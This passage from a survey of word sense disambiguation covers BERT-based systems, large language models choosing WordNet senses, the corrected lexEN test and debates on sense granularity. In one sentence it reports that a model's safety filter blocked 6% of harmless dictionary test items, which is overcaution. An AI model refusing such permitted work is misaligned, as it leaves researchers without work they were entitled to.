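where the sum runs over the word's candidate senses *k*. Training adjusts both copies so that the correct definition gets the highest probability. Since every sense has a definition, BEM can choose one that never occurs in the training sentences.

EWISER also uses the relations between concepts in WordNet. It starts from sense vectors like those of LMMS and makes each concept's score depend partly on the scores of related concepts. For example, a high score for the general concept of a financial institution can raise the score for the financial sense of *bank*.

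ESCHER puts the sentence and all the candidate definitions into a single text and learns to mark the right definition, much as a reading-comprehension system marks the answer to a question in a passage. Unlike GlossBERT, it can compare the definitions with one another. ConSeC also includes in the text the definitions it has already chosen for nearby words, so the definition chosen for *loan* can help it choose one for *bank*.

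The ESCHER and ConSeC scores in the next table come from *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), and the other scores come from Loureiro and colleagues.

| System | Year | Added to the pre-trained model and SemCor | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average, BERT-large | 2021 | nothing | 73.5 |
| LMMS | 2019 | WordNet relations, definitions | 75.4 |
| GlossBERT | 2019 | definitions, further training | 77.0 |
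| BEM | 2020 | definitions, further training | 79.0 |
| EWISER | 2020 | relations, definitions, other resources | 80.1 |
| ESCHER | 2021 | all definitions compared together | 80.7 |
| ConSeC | 2021 | also the definitions of nearby words | 82.0 |

In 2019, Loïc Vial and colleagues instead fed BERT's vectors into additional transformer layers and used WordNet to merge the labels of related senses, so that rare senses could share training examples with common ones. A combination of several such models scored 79.0.

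BERT's vectors and the SemCor labels together account for the first 8.7 points above the baseline. Definitions, relations and further training account for up to 8.5 more, although ESCHER and ConSeC also started from newer pre-trained models. Definitions help little unless a system can match them with contexts. An earlier method that compared the two using static embeddings scored 63.7, slightly below the baseline, but it had no labelled sentences to learn from, so comparing it with BEM is not fair.

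### Twenty nouns with clear senses

Loureiro and colleagues created CoarseWSD-20 to test BERT with plenty of examples and senses that people find easy to distinguish. The dataset contains Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns with two to five senses each. *Crane*, for example, is a machine or a bird, and *java* is an island or a programming language. People chose the right sense in at least 96% of the sentences for every word except *bass* (90%) and *club* (86%).

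The researchers reported both accuracy and macro-F1, which gives every sense of a word equal weight. For example, *pitcher* means a baseball player in 2,806 of its test sentences and a jug in 13, so always choosing the baseball player gives an accuracy of 99.5% but a macro-F1 of 49.9. The table shows averages over the 20 words. The static baseline averages the fastText vectors of the words in the sentence and trains a linear classifier on the result.

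| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest sense | 66.5 | 33.2 |
| fastText, no pre-trained vectors | 90.0 | 76.5 |
| fastText, pre-trained static vectors | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT-large, nearest average | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| BERT-large, further trained on each word | 97.5 | 95.1 |

Static embeddings came within 2 points of the accuracy achieved by choosing the sense with the nearest average BERT vector. They did better on *bass*, 94.2 to 84.5. With enough labelled sentences, the surrounding words are usually sufficient to separate clear senses without contextual vectors.

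The static classifier was far behind BERT on macro-F1 because it did badly on rare senses. For *deck*, which is usually part of a ship and occasionally part of a building, it scored 57.1, against 95.7 for BERT. Part of this gap comes from the classifier rather than the vectors. A trained classifier learns to favour common senses, while the nearest-average method ignores how common each sense is. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of sentences for each sense, the static classifier's score for *deck* rose by 28 points. Its average macro-F1 rose to 89.5, still about 6 points below BERT's. Its accuracy fell to 88.0, because the test sentences were unbalanced and favouring common senses raises accuracy on them.

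### Learning a sense from one example

The difference between the two kinds of vector was much larger with few labelled sentences. The next table shows accuracy with one, three and ten labelled sentences per sense, averaged over three random selections of those sentences. The static method again uses pre-trained fastText vectors, and the BERT-large method picks the sense whose average vector is nearest.

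| Word | Static, 1 | Static, 3 | Static, 10 | BERT, 1 | BERT, 3 | BERT, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bank* | 38.4 | 70.1 | 80.7 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| *spring* | 46.0 | 57.6 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| *mole* | 48.7 | 63.3 | 75.9 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 |
| *crane* | 52.7 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| *club* | 35.2 | 47.7 | 60.2 | 54.1 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

One sentence about a river bank and one about a savings bank can show a system which occurrences belong to which sense, but they cannot teach it everything that distinguishes the two, so BERT's vectors must already contain the distinction. This is some of the best evidence in the disambiguation literature that pre-training alone separates clear senses. Across all 20 words, Loureiro and colleagues found that three sentences per sense were enough for competitive results and that further examples added little.

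The comparison still exaggerates the weakness of static embeddings, because the two methods also learn differently. When the researchers trained BERT-large further on one sentence per sense of *bank*, its accuracy was 58.0%. In three runs, it misclassified 1%, 60% and 70% of the financial uses as river banks. The same model was 99% accurate with the nearest-average method. Static vectors might also have done better with nearest averages, which the researchers did not try.

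With so few examples, BERT was also biased towards certain senses, such as the programming sense of *java* and the ship sense of *deck*. This bias must have come from pre-training, because every sense had the same number of labelled sentences. A nearby number could also cause errors. In a sentence about a Roman square with two temples, BERT tended to treat *square* as a square number.

### Large language models that choose from a list

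In more recent studies, researchers do not train on SemCor. They give a large language model the sentence and a list of definitions, and ask it to pick one. Philippov and colleagues summarise earlier work of this kind and note that many of the scores cannot be compared because the studies used different test sets, prompts and measures.

In a 2025 study by Domenico Meconi and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 83.2 on a revised version of the standard test after seeing a few examples in its prompt. ConSeC, a system trained specifically for the task, scored 83.0. GPT-4o did much better than ConSeC on unusually hard items and on other kinds of text. On a random sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25. GPT-4o's results also varied by about 5 points with the wording of the prompt.

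Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models in 2026. They showed each model the target word in its sentence, five preceding sentences and one following sentence. Below this came a numbered list of the word's WordNet senses with definitions, synonyms and examples. These are some of the results on their corrected test, with each model at its best setting:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% |
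| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6% |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0% |
| Commonest sense | 61.6% |

The differences between the top three models are too small to rank them reliably. Claude Fable 5's safety filter also blocked 6% of the items, which the researchers gave to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Even Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored more than 8 points higher than ConSeC's 84.9. The smallest models hardly did better than always choosing the most common sense, so pre-training does not guarantee that a model can choose the right sense from a list.

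### How the researchers corrected the test

These scores are much higher than GPT-4o's partly because the models are better and partly because the test changed. A few wrong labels in the test hardly affect the comparison when a system is right 80% of the time, but at 95% they can cause as many apparent errors as the model's own mistakes do.

Marco Maru and colleagues had already revised the test in 2022. They corrected many labels and removed the SemEval-2007 items and the words with only one sense, which left 4,917 items. Philippov and colleagues then used eight variants of GPT-5.5 to look for remaining errors. They flagged 363 items as suspect because at least six variants disagreed with the label.

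Three professional lexicographers reviewed these items independently. They saw the sentence and all the WordNet senses but not the old label or the models' answers. The screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the automated systems had identified as plausible, but the lexicographers were warned that the right answer might not be among them. The researchers adopted a sense if at least two lexicographers chose it. They changed 211 labels, kept 96 and removed 56 items on which the lexicographers could not agree or found no suitable answer. The resulting test, lexEN, has 4,861 items.

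Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about companies that won stakes in two of ten auctioned fields, the label for *field* was cleared farmland, and the lexicographers changed it to an area with something valuable underground. Other corrections depended on finer distinctions. For bells "calling the faithful to evensong", the old label for *call* was the sense of calling a meeting. The lexicographers changed it to the sense of asking someone to come, because the bells call people, not an event.

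To separate the effect of the labels from that of the models, Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers against all three sets of labels:

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | lexEN labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
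| ESCHER | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| Commonest sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

Grading the same answers against the corrected labels instead of the original ones raised GPT-5.5's score by 10.2 points. Its lead over ConSeC grew from less than 4 points to nearly 11, so the original scores had understated the difference between them.

The review of suspect labels favours GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers checked only items on which it disagreed with the label. If GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer as the label, nobody checked the item and the model still got credit. But this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Claude Fable 5, which appeared after the items were selected, gained 3.3 points in the last step, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 went from wrong to right on 177 items and from right to wrong on 17.

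The same result makes it less likely that the models had memorised the published answers. A model that had memorised them would have kept giving the old labels and scored lower when the lexicographers changed them.

The number of errors left in the test is uncertain because the lexicographers did not check a random sample of the other 4,554 items. Five model families not used in the selection all disagreed with the label on only 16 of these items, but models can make the same mistakes. A score of 95.6% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 usually chooses the sense an expert would, but a half-point difference between two models is little evidence that one is better.

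### Better labels for older systems

SemCor might contain similar errors, which would affect every system trained on it. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B each choose a new label for all 226,036 labelled words in SemCor. GPT-5.5's labels differed from the originals in 21.3% of cases, and Gemma's in 21.9%. For verbs, the figure was about 30%. No lexicographer checked the new labels, so these figures don't measure SemCor's error rate.

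The researchers then trained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC on both the original SemCor and GPT-5.5's version, keeping everything else the same. They also built a new system, Glite LENS, which works like BEM but uses a newer pre-trained model, more context and updated training methods. They tested all four systems on the standard test and the 2022 revision, which people labelled without using GPT-5.5. The starting scores of the older systems differ slightly from those in the previous table.

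| System | Standard test, old SemCor | Standard test, new SemCor | 2022 revision, old SemCor | 2022 revision, new SemCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| Glite LENS | 80.8 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 87.4 |

Every system improved on both tests, agreeing more often with human labels. Agreement should have fallen if the new labels had only taught the systems GPT-5.5's habits, so most of the new labels that affected the results were probably corrections. The systems may also have picked up some of GPT-5.5's knowledge of word senses from these labels.

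The table also helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the model. On the standard test, new training labels raised BEM's score by 3.4 points. Keeping the old labels but replacing BEM with Glite LENS raised the score by 3.2 points. Poor training labels thus held back the systems of around 2020 about as much as their older design did, and a BERT-type model could score higher than the roughly 80 they reached.

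### Rare senses

Relabelling SemCor improved accuracy mainly on less common senses. Philippov and colleagues divided the test items by whether the correct sense was the first in WordNet, which usually lists the most common sense first. For the three older systems, accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on the other senses and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on first senses. On a set of especially hard items, none of which used a word's first sense, BEM gained 23 points.

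The original annotators of SemCor seem to have chosen the first sense too often. It accounted for 73.7% of their labels but 68.1% of GPT-5.5's. A system trained on the original labels learns to choose it too often as well, so it appears unable to recognise rare senses. Some of the weakness with rare senses in earlier studies may therefore have come from SemCor rather than the pre-trained model.

The results on CoarseWSD-20 are similar. With only 1% of the training sentences, BERT-large scored 91.6 on each word's rarest sense when researchers gave each occurrence the sense with the nearest average vector, but 52.1 when they trained the model further on those sentences. Both methods started with the same vectors, so the information about the rare sense was available to both. But the test covers only 20 nouns with clearly different senses, so the good results may not hold for the rare senses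 of a verb like *run*.

### What choosing from a list tests

Listing a word's senses by frequency gives a model a useful hint, since the first sense is right 61.6% of the time on lexEN. To see how much the best models rely on this, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the lists so that the first sense was right only 25.2% of the time. The average accuracy of five models fell by just 0.2 points. The models chose the same sense as before on about 96% of the items, even though it had usually moved elsewhere in the list, so they were choosing senses by content rather than position.

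The target sentence provides most of the information the models need. With only that sentence and a shorter version of the list, GPT-5.5 scored 94.2%, a point less than with the full prompt at the same setting. Adding the surrounding sentences improved the accuracy of two Gemma models by less than a point.

But the scores depend partly on the list, which gives the model the possible senses and describes how they differ. The model only has to choose the description that fits, which it could do by comparing the definitions with the sentence, even if it had never learned to distinguish those senses on its own. Philippov and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what the models could do without a list.

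The test also does not measure whether a model can notice that the right sense is missing. One of the original sentences expressed a wish that political leaders were mute, meaning silent by choice, but WordNet's only sense of *mute* was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. All three lexicographers said that no answer was possible, and the researchers removed the item, so a model that had confidently chosen the medical sense would not have lost any points.

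GPT-4o's results illustrate how much a list of possible senses can help. It matched ConSeC when Meconi and colleagues gave it such a list. When Mosolova and colleagues asked it to group a word's occurrences by meaning without a list, it did worse than simply putting them all in one group. The second task was also harder because the model had to keep track of hundreds of sentences in a single prompt. But that task tests more directly whether a model has learned the senses of words for itself.

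## How finely meanings should be divided

To test whether a model distinguishes a word's senses, researchers have to decide how many senses the word has, and dictionaries differ on the number. In the mid-1990s, Longman's dictionary for learners of English gave *knife* one sense, an object with a blade, while the COBUILD dictionary separated the weapon from the cutlery. A model that grouped uses of *knife* as a weapon separately from its uses as cutlery would match COBUILD but not Longman.

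### Senses as groups of uses

Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, argues that such disagreements have no right answer because senses exist only relative to a purpose. He starts from how lexicographers work. They collect the corpus lines that contain a word, sort them into groups of similar lines, and write a definition based on what each group has in common. On his view, the occurrences are the basic facts, and a sense is a summary of some of them.

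How finely to divide a word's meanings depends on who will use the result. A program that translates English into Italian needs to separate a dog's bark from a tree's, because Italian has a different word for each. It also depends on the corpus. About 97% of the uses of *handbag* in the British National Corpus refer to the ordinary bag. The rest include handbags as the weapon of angry old ladies and "handbag" as a label for a kind of dance music, fashionable around 1990. A general dictionary can omit the music sense, but one covering 1990s music journalism would have to include it. Lexicographers also have to list separate meanings because publishers and readers expect them to, even if a word's uses don't divide that way.

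Linguists have devised tests that might settle how many meanings a word has without reference to a purpose. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought a fish or that both brought a weapon, but not that they brought one of each. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is true even if one raised his left hand and the other his right. By this test, *pike* has two meanings, while *hand* has one that covers both left and right hands. But Kilgarriff finds little evidence that the tests help where intuitions are unclear. For example, it is unclear whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that she bought plants and he bought food. Answers seem to vary between people and between test sentences.

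Hanks, in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, raises a similar doubt after more than 30 years of writing and editing dictionary definitions.

Nearly everyone agrees on some divisions. Kilgarriff accepts this for *pike*, which he calls a limiting case, since almost anyone with a reason to read a sentence about a pike has a reason to separate the fish from the weapon. The same is true of the two meanings of *bank*. So a model can be plainly wrong about homonyms even if his argument is right. His argument applies to the many words, like *bean* and *knife*, where careful readers would disagree about whether to make a division.

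Kilgarriff describes the sorting of corpus lines by comparing each line to a point in space, at a measurable distance from the others. Contextual vectors are literally such points, but they do not determine how close two points must be to count as the same sense. Clustering programs had great trouble deciding this.

### Ratings instead of a single choice

Most annotation projects ask people to choose the one best sense for each occurrence of a word, which hides any doubt about the boundaries between senses. Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013), in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, instead asked for ratings on a scale. In one task, people rated how well each dictionary sense of a word applied to a given occurrence. In another, they rated how similar two occurrences of the same word were in meaning, without seeing any dictionary senses. The researchers chose people with no training in sense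 annotation, because training on a fixed list might have taught them to treat each sense as applying either fully or not at all.

People used the whole scale and often rated more than one sense of the same occurrence highly. Coarser sense lists did not solve this. Suppose senses A and B both fit one occurrence, B and C both fit another, and only A fits a third. Merging all three senses would remove the overlaps but also lose the distinction that the third occurrence requires. Erk and colleagues found that the ratings were often inconsistent with any division into separate senses. The ratings correlated well between annotators and with the single senses that people chose in the traditional way, so they were not just noise.

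The similarity ratings also obeyed the triangle inequality. If d is the distance in meaning between two occurrences, then

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

Earlier psychological studies had found that similarity ratings for words without context violate this rule. Reisinger and Mooney's *club* example suggests why, since *club* is close to both *bat* and *association*, which are not close to each other. A single occurrence of *club* usually has only one of these meanings, and so is close to only one of the two words. Human judgements of similarity in context are therefore compatible with a contextual model's space, which has one point for each occurrence.

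Annotators agree more often when senses are coarser. They agreed on 78.6% of the labels in SemCor and 72.5% of those in Senseval-3, both of which use WordNet senses. The OntoNotes project merged senses to reach 90% agreement, and most words reached that level. *Leave* never did, even after several attempts to divide its meanings differently. Erk and colleagues suggest that some words may have no set of senses distinct enough for consistent labelling, but add that nobody has a clear measure of how common such words are.

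### Lexicographers on the hardest cases

The 363 suspect items that three professional lexicographers reviewed for the lexEN test show how far experts agree on difficult cases. Philippov and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C),

where P is the average share of items on which two of the lexicographers made the same choice, and C is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For WordNet senses, P was 54.4% and C only about 1.5%, so κ was (0.544 − 0.015)/(1 − 0.015), or 0.537. By the usual conventions this is moderate agreement. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for just 35.5% of the items.

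One item stated that there was "no evidence" a jury had been driven by passion. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of *evidence*, grounds for belief. The third chose the legal sense because the sentence was about a court ruling. Another item quoted a researcher with the verb *says*. WordNet has different senses for uttering something aloud and for declaring an opinion, and the text did not show whether the researcher had spoken or written the words.

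The researchers then kept the lexicographers' choices but merged similar senses, using groups that their company, Glite, had developed for a learners' dictionary. After merging, all three lexicographers agreed on 63.1% of the items, and κ rose to 0.740. Their original choices for "fundamental insights" had differed so much that the item was excluded from the test, but with merged senses their choices were unanimous.

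Philippov and colleagues repeated the calculation with three public lists that group WordNet senses by topic or broad category. The table also shows the average accuracy of three leading models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test.

| Sense list | Agreement between lexicographers (κ) | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet, unmerged | 0.537 | 66.3% |
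| WordNet Domains | 0.575 | 81.2% |
| CSI | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| WordNet supersenses | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| Glite | 0.740 | 87.0% |

Every merged list improved both figures. Some improvement is inevitable, because merging can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly merged senses into groups of the same sizes as Glite's, repeating this 1,000 times. Random merging raised the three models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, while Glite's groups raised it by 19 to 22. Glite's groups therefore join senses that experts and models confuse.

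The best results come from the researchers' own list, Glite, but its advantage has some outside support. For 100 words with several senses, Glite's groups matched the consensus of five professional dictionaries more closely than the public lists did. On average, the dictionaries divided each word's WordNet senses into 3.2 groups, compared with 2.9 in Glite and 4.4 separate senses in WordNet.

These are unusually difficult items, so the low agreement does not apply to ordinary text. On the full test, the best models choose the right WordNet sense about 95% of the time, and merging senses using Glite's groups raises their accuracy to almost 99%.

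### The best models against the experts

The same 307 items show whether a model agrees with the lexicographers as closely as they agree with one another. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa (the version of kappa for two raters) for each kind of pair.

| Pair | WordNet senses | Glite's merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| Lexicographer and Claude Fable 5 | 0.557 | 0.816 |
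| Lexicographer and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.544 | 0.814 |
| Lexicographer and GPT-5.5 | 0.544 | 0.807 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With WordNet's fine senses, even Claude Fable 5 agreed with the lexicographers less than the lexicographers agreed with one another. The gap averaged about 0.05 across the three models and was statistically significant. It disappeared with merged senses and was not significant with the three public lists, although the result for WordNet Domains was too uncertain to show that models and experts were equivalent.

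The comparison at the fine level is probably slightly unfair to the models, because an item stayed in the test only if at least two lexicographers chose the same sense. This rule removed the cases where the experts agreed least.

The models' high agreement with one another does not show that they are right, since they learned from similar text and can make the same mistakes. In a sentence about a "180-page negotiation text", all three models labelled *negotiation* as a discussion aimed at an agreement, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. Glite's list puts both senses in one group, so the models' choice counts as an error only at the fine level.

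### Same or different, without a list

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context task, in which test-takers judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, without seeing a list of senses. The sentences are examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of verbs. A pair counts as the same if both sentences illustrate one dictionary sense, as with polluted air and the air from an open window, and as different if they illustrate two, as with the bed of a river and a bed for sleeping. The task therefore still depends on a sense inventory.

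Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were directly linked in WordNet or belonged to the same broad category, to avoid WordNet's finest distinctions. People who judged pairs without definitions matched the labels 80% of the time on the remaining pairs, but only 57% of the time on a sample of the removed ones.

A static vector for the target word alone can do no better than chance on this task. Comparing the average word2vec vector of all the words in each sentence gave 58.7% accuracy. ELMo reached at most 57.7%, while BERT's vectors for the target word reached 65.5%.

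Early large language models did surprisingly badly when researchers simply asked them the questions. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, scored close to chance, as GPT-3 had. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) suspected in *WiC is Not WSD* that part of the difficulty was the lack of a list of meanings. Without one, a model has to work out both what the word means in each sentence and how finely the annotators divided meanings.

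They tested this with six open models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. For coarse senses, they made 2,798 pairs from CoarseWSD-20 sentences. For fine senses, they made 1,185 new pairs from WordNet's examples, because models might have memorised the original test. The table shows average accuracy with and without a list of candidate senses, and with and without an instruction to explain the word's meaning before answering. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

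| What the prompt included | Coarse senses | Fine senses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two sentences | 74.9% | 67.7% |
| Request for written reasoning | 78.5% | 66.8% |
| List of candidate senses | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Both | 84.9% | 71.4% |

The list helped with both coarse and fine senses, but written reasoning helped only with coarse ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model asked to explain its answer gives too much weight to small differences between the two sentences, and so separates uses that share a sense.

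The word *club* illustrates the problem. The coarse data give the same meaning to a tennis club that someone joins and a club that votes to raise its membership fees, since both are organised groups. A model may separate a sporting or social club from a body that makes administrative decisions, and answer that the meanings differ. Such a model interprets both sentences correctly but divides the word more finely than the annotators did. The larger DeepSeek model, without a list or written reasoning, was right on 96% of the pairs for *bank* but only 66% of those for *club*.

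Zhou and colleagues caution that granularity alone may not explain the gains from the list. A list of definitions also gives the model the word's possible meanings, which could help a model that had not learned one of the senses. The lexEN results avoid this problem because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed.

Even with the list and written reasoning, the models did worse on the coarse pairs than when choosing the sense of a word in one sentence, where they averaged 92.7%. Some of this gap is expected because a pair involves two choices. If each choice is right 92.7% of the time and errors are independent, both are right only about 86% of the time. When the researchers had the models choose a sense for each sentence separately and then compared the two choices automatically, average accuracy was about 89%, against 84.9% for a direct answer. This difference of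 about 4 points suggests that models do not always apply a list of senses consistently when they answer directly. The gain came mainly from the smaller models, especially the smaller Mistral model, which improved from 61.5% to 82.3%.

### Ignorance or a different division

A model can score low because it misidentifies a word's meaning in a sentence, or because it divides senses differently from the test. The errors offer some evidence for the second explanation. On the coarse pairs, with neither a list nor written reasoning, the models correctly labelled 94.0% of the pairs with different meanings but only 55.8% of those with the same meaning. A model that often misidentified meanings should also have labelled many different meanings as the same. However, a model that answered "different" whenever the sentences looked unlike each other would produce a similar pattern, so the scores alone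 cannot show which explanation is right.

Zhou and colleagues therefore had people examine a sample of the models' errors. The reviewers first judged each pair themselves, then read the model's explanation and decided whether the model had made a mistake.

| Reviewers' judgement | Coarse senses (120 errors) | Fine senses (140 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right after all | 39 | 76 |
| It misunderstood the word in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
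| It understood both uses but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |

For fine senses, the reviewers accepted more than half of the supposed errors, and only 14% were misunderstandings. For coarse senses, misunderstandings were the largest group, at 45%. A low score on coarse senses is therefore better evidence that a model doesn't know a word's meanings than a low score on fine senses is.

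The reviewers also noted when a model had divided meanings too finely or too coarsely. For coarse senses, they found 32 cases that were too fine and none that were too coarse. For fine senses, they found 31 that were too fine and 14 that were too coarse. So these models tended to divide meanings more finely than people do. However, a single person reviewed most of the items, and persuasive explanations from the models may have made some wrong answers look acceptable. The six models are also much weaker than the best ones of 2026, which may divide meanings differently.

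The same ambiguity affects tests in which a program groups a word's occurrences without a list of senses. In the *arms* example of Yenicelik and colleagues, BERT's vectors for a person's arms fell into two groups, and those for weapons had their own group. The split lowers the score because WordNet has one sense for both groups of limbs, but it does not show that BERT fails to separate limbs from weapons. Merging WordNet's senses would not improve the score, since the two groups already share a label. Researchers would have to merge BERT's groups instead, and then check whether limbs and weapons were still in separate groups.

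## What the evidence implies about lexical meaning in models

A model may separate the uses of a word without knowing what the word means. An argument that sense distinctions do show some knowledge of meaning needs four premises:

1. A model's contextual vectors vary systematically with the sense of a word.
2. The model uses this variation when it predicts text.
3. A system that does both represents word senses.
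4. Representing word senses is at least part of knowing what words mean.

Experiments can test the first two premises. The other two also depend on what counts as representation and as meaning, which philosophers dispute.

### Whether models track and use senses

The first premise requires only that a word's sense affects its vector when other things are equal. This can be true even though vectors vary with almost everything in a sentence. BERT's vectors sometimes group by syntax or sentiment instead of sense, and a change of wording moves a word's vector even if the word's meaning stays the same. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that sense does have an effect, since the vectors of the same words varied more when the sentences mixed more senses. The evidence is strong for homonyms and weaker for closely related senses.

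In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) give a small example using BERT's last-layer vectors for *bank* in three sentences. They measured each vector's cosine similarity to the vectors of four other words, which they put in the sentence "She sees the ___".

| Word compared with *bank* | She sees the bank | She swims toward the bank | She deposits it at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
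| *treasury* | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| *ATM* | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| *shore* | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| *beach* | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

BERT's representation of *bank* was closer to *shore* and *beach* when the sentence mentioned swimming, and closer to financial words when it mentioned a deposit. BERT also distinguished *lead* the metal from *lead* the advantage. GPT-2 gave similar results for *bank*, but its representation of *lead* was closer to the advantage sense in every sentence, even "She lifted the lead".

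The second premise requires the model to use these differences. Swapping vectors between sentences shows that it does, because the predictions follow the swapped vector. However, a swap transfers everything in the vector, including information about topic and grammar. Ait Hou and Hwa came closer to isolating sense by disabling neurons selective for one sense of a word, which harmed predictions mainly in sentences with that sense. Scott and colleagues disabled single layers in three GPT-type models. The models depended on different layers but separated meanings equally well, so there is probably no mechanism that all models share.

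### Whether this amounts to representing senses

Lake and Murphy point out that their test is not very demanding. It shows that the vector of *lead* moves towards those of *iron* and *metal*, but not that it contains what people know about the metal, such as that it is heavy, is poisonous and blocks radiation. Simpler programs can also tell some senses apart by averaging the vectors of the surrounding words.

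But people's knowledge of a sense also comes in degrees. Someone can understand which kind of lead a plumber is talking about without knowing that it blocks radiation. It is more useful to ask how much the distinction affects what the model predicts. If "She lifted the lead" only makes the word *iron* more likely, saying that the model represents a sense would be an overstatement. The case for a sense is much stronger if the model also predicts that the object was heavy, that it would sink and that she should wash her hands. The swapping experiments measured only next-word predictions, so they test a small part of this.

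Another objection is that there may be no senses for a model to represent if, as Kilgarriff argues, senses exist only relative to a purpose. This matters little for homonyms, but for words like *knife* the third premise has to be weaker. A model represents differences between uses, and lexicographers or readers decide which of those differences separate senses.

### Three accounts of polysemy

If a model does represent senses, it could do so in several ways. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, compares the transformer with three accounts of how people might store polysemous words:

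| Account | What people store for *newspaper* | What the context does |
|---|---|---|
| List of senses | Separate entries for the organisation, the object and the content | Selects an entry |
| Core meaning | One general meaning | Adjusts that meaning |
| Continuous space | A region of possible uses, with no need for an entry | Picks out a point in the region |

A list of senses for each word is the simplest account, but it treats *newspaper* the same way as *bank*, although people process polysemous words and homonyms differently. It also does not easily account for new senses, which speakers can always create.

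*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on invented nouns, for which they cannot have learned a list of senses. Each of its 60 pairs of sentences follows a short context that presents an invented noun as a container or as its contents. For example, if someone rinses a *glempkit* under the tap, it must be a container. The test compares which of two continuations the models prefer with which two native speakers prefer. The paper's subtitle states that "models coerce", meaning that they use context to determine what type of thing a noun stands for, which a model could not do with only a stored list of senses.

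Supporters of a core meaning disagree about what it contains. It could be incomplete until the context adds something, or so rich that the context has to select from it. It could also be one of the ordinary senses, from which speakers derive the others. All three versions need a principled way to separate the core meaning of a word like "newspaper" from general knowledge about newspapers.

On the continuous account, a word with one meaning occupies a point in a space, a homonym occupies two or more separate points, and a polysemous word occupies a region, which allows for any number of slightly different uses. The simplest version of this account does not explain why the uses of *book* fall mostly into two groups, the object and its content, though some versions add clusters within the region.

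*On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (Elman, 2009) suggests that people may have no mental dictionary. The evidence comes from experiments on how quickly people use their knowledge of events. After seeing *arresting* on its own, people name both *cop* and *crook* faster. After "She arrested the", they name only *crook* faster, and after "She was arrested by the", only *cop*. People normally expect shoppers to save money and lifeguards to save children, but in a story about a disaster they expect both to save children. A dictionary entry for *save* would have to include all such knowledge, or else leave out much of what people use to understand the verb.

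Elman proposes that a word is a stimulus that changes a person's mental state, and that its effect depends on the state the person is already in. A small neural network illustrates the idea. Its state after "A person uses a saw to cut" leads it to predict something like a tree, while its state after "A butcher uses a saw to cut" leads it to predict meat. The knowledge is in the network's weights, not in an entry for *cut*. Elman concedes that a sufficiently rich dictionary might explain the same experiments, and that the network lacks people's direct experience of events.

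*From Lexicon to Flexicon* describes Gary Libben's related criticism that thinking of the mental dictionary as static has made it harder to model how a person's vocabulary changes, especially in second-language learners.

### Grindrod's transformer theory

A transformer does not exactly fit any of the three accounts. It has one starting vector per word, so it does not store a separate entry for each sense. This vector resembles a core meaning that the layers adjust, while the later vectors can fall anywhere in a continuous space. Grindrod calls this combination the "transformer theory" of meaning.

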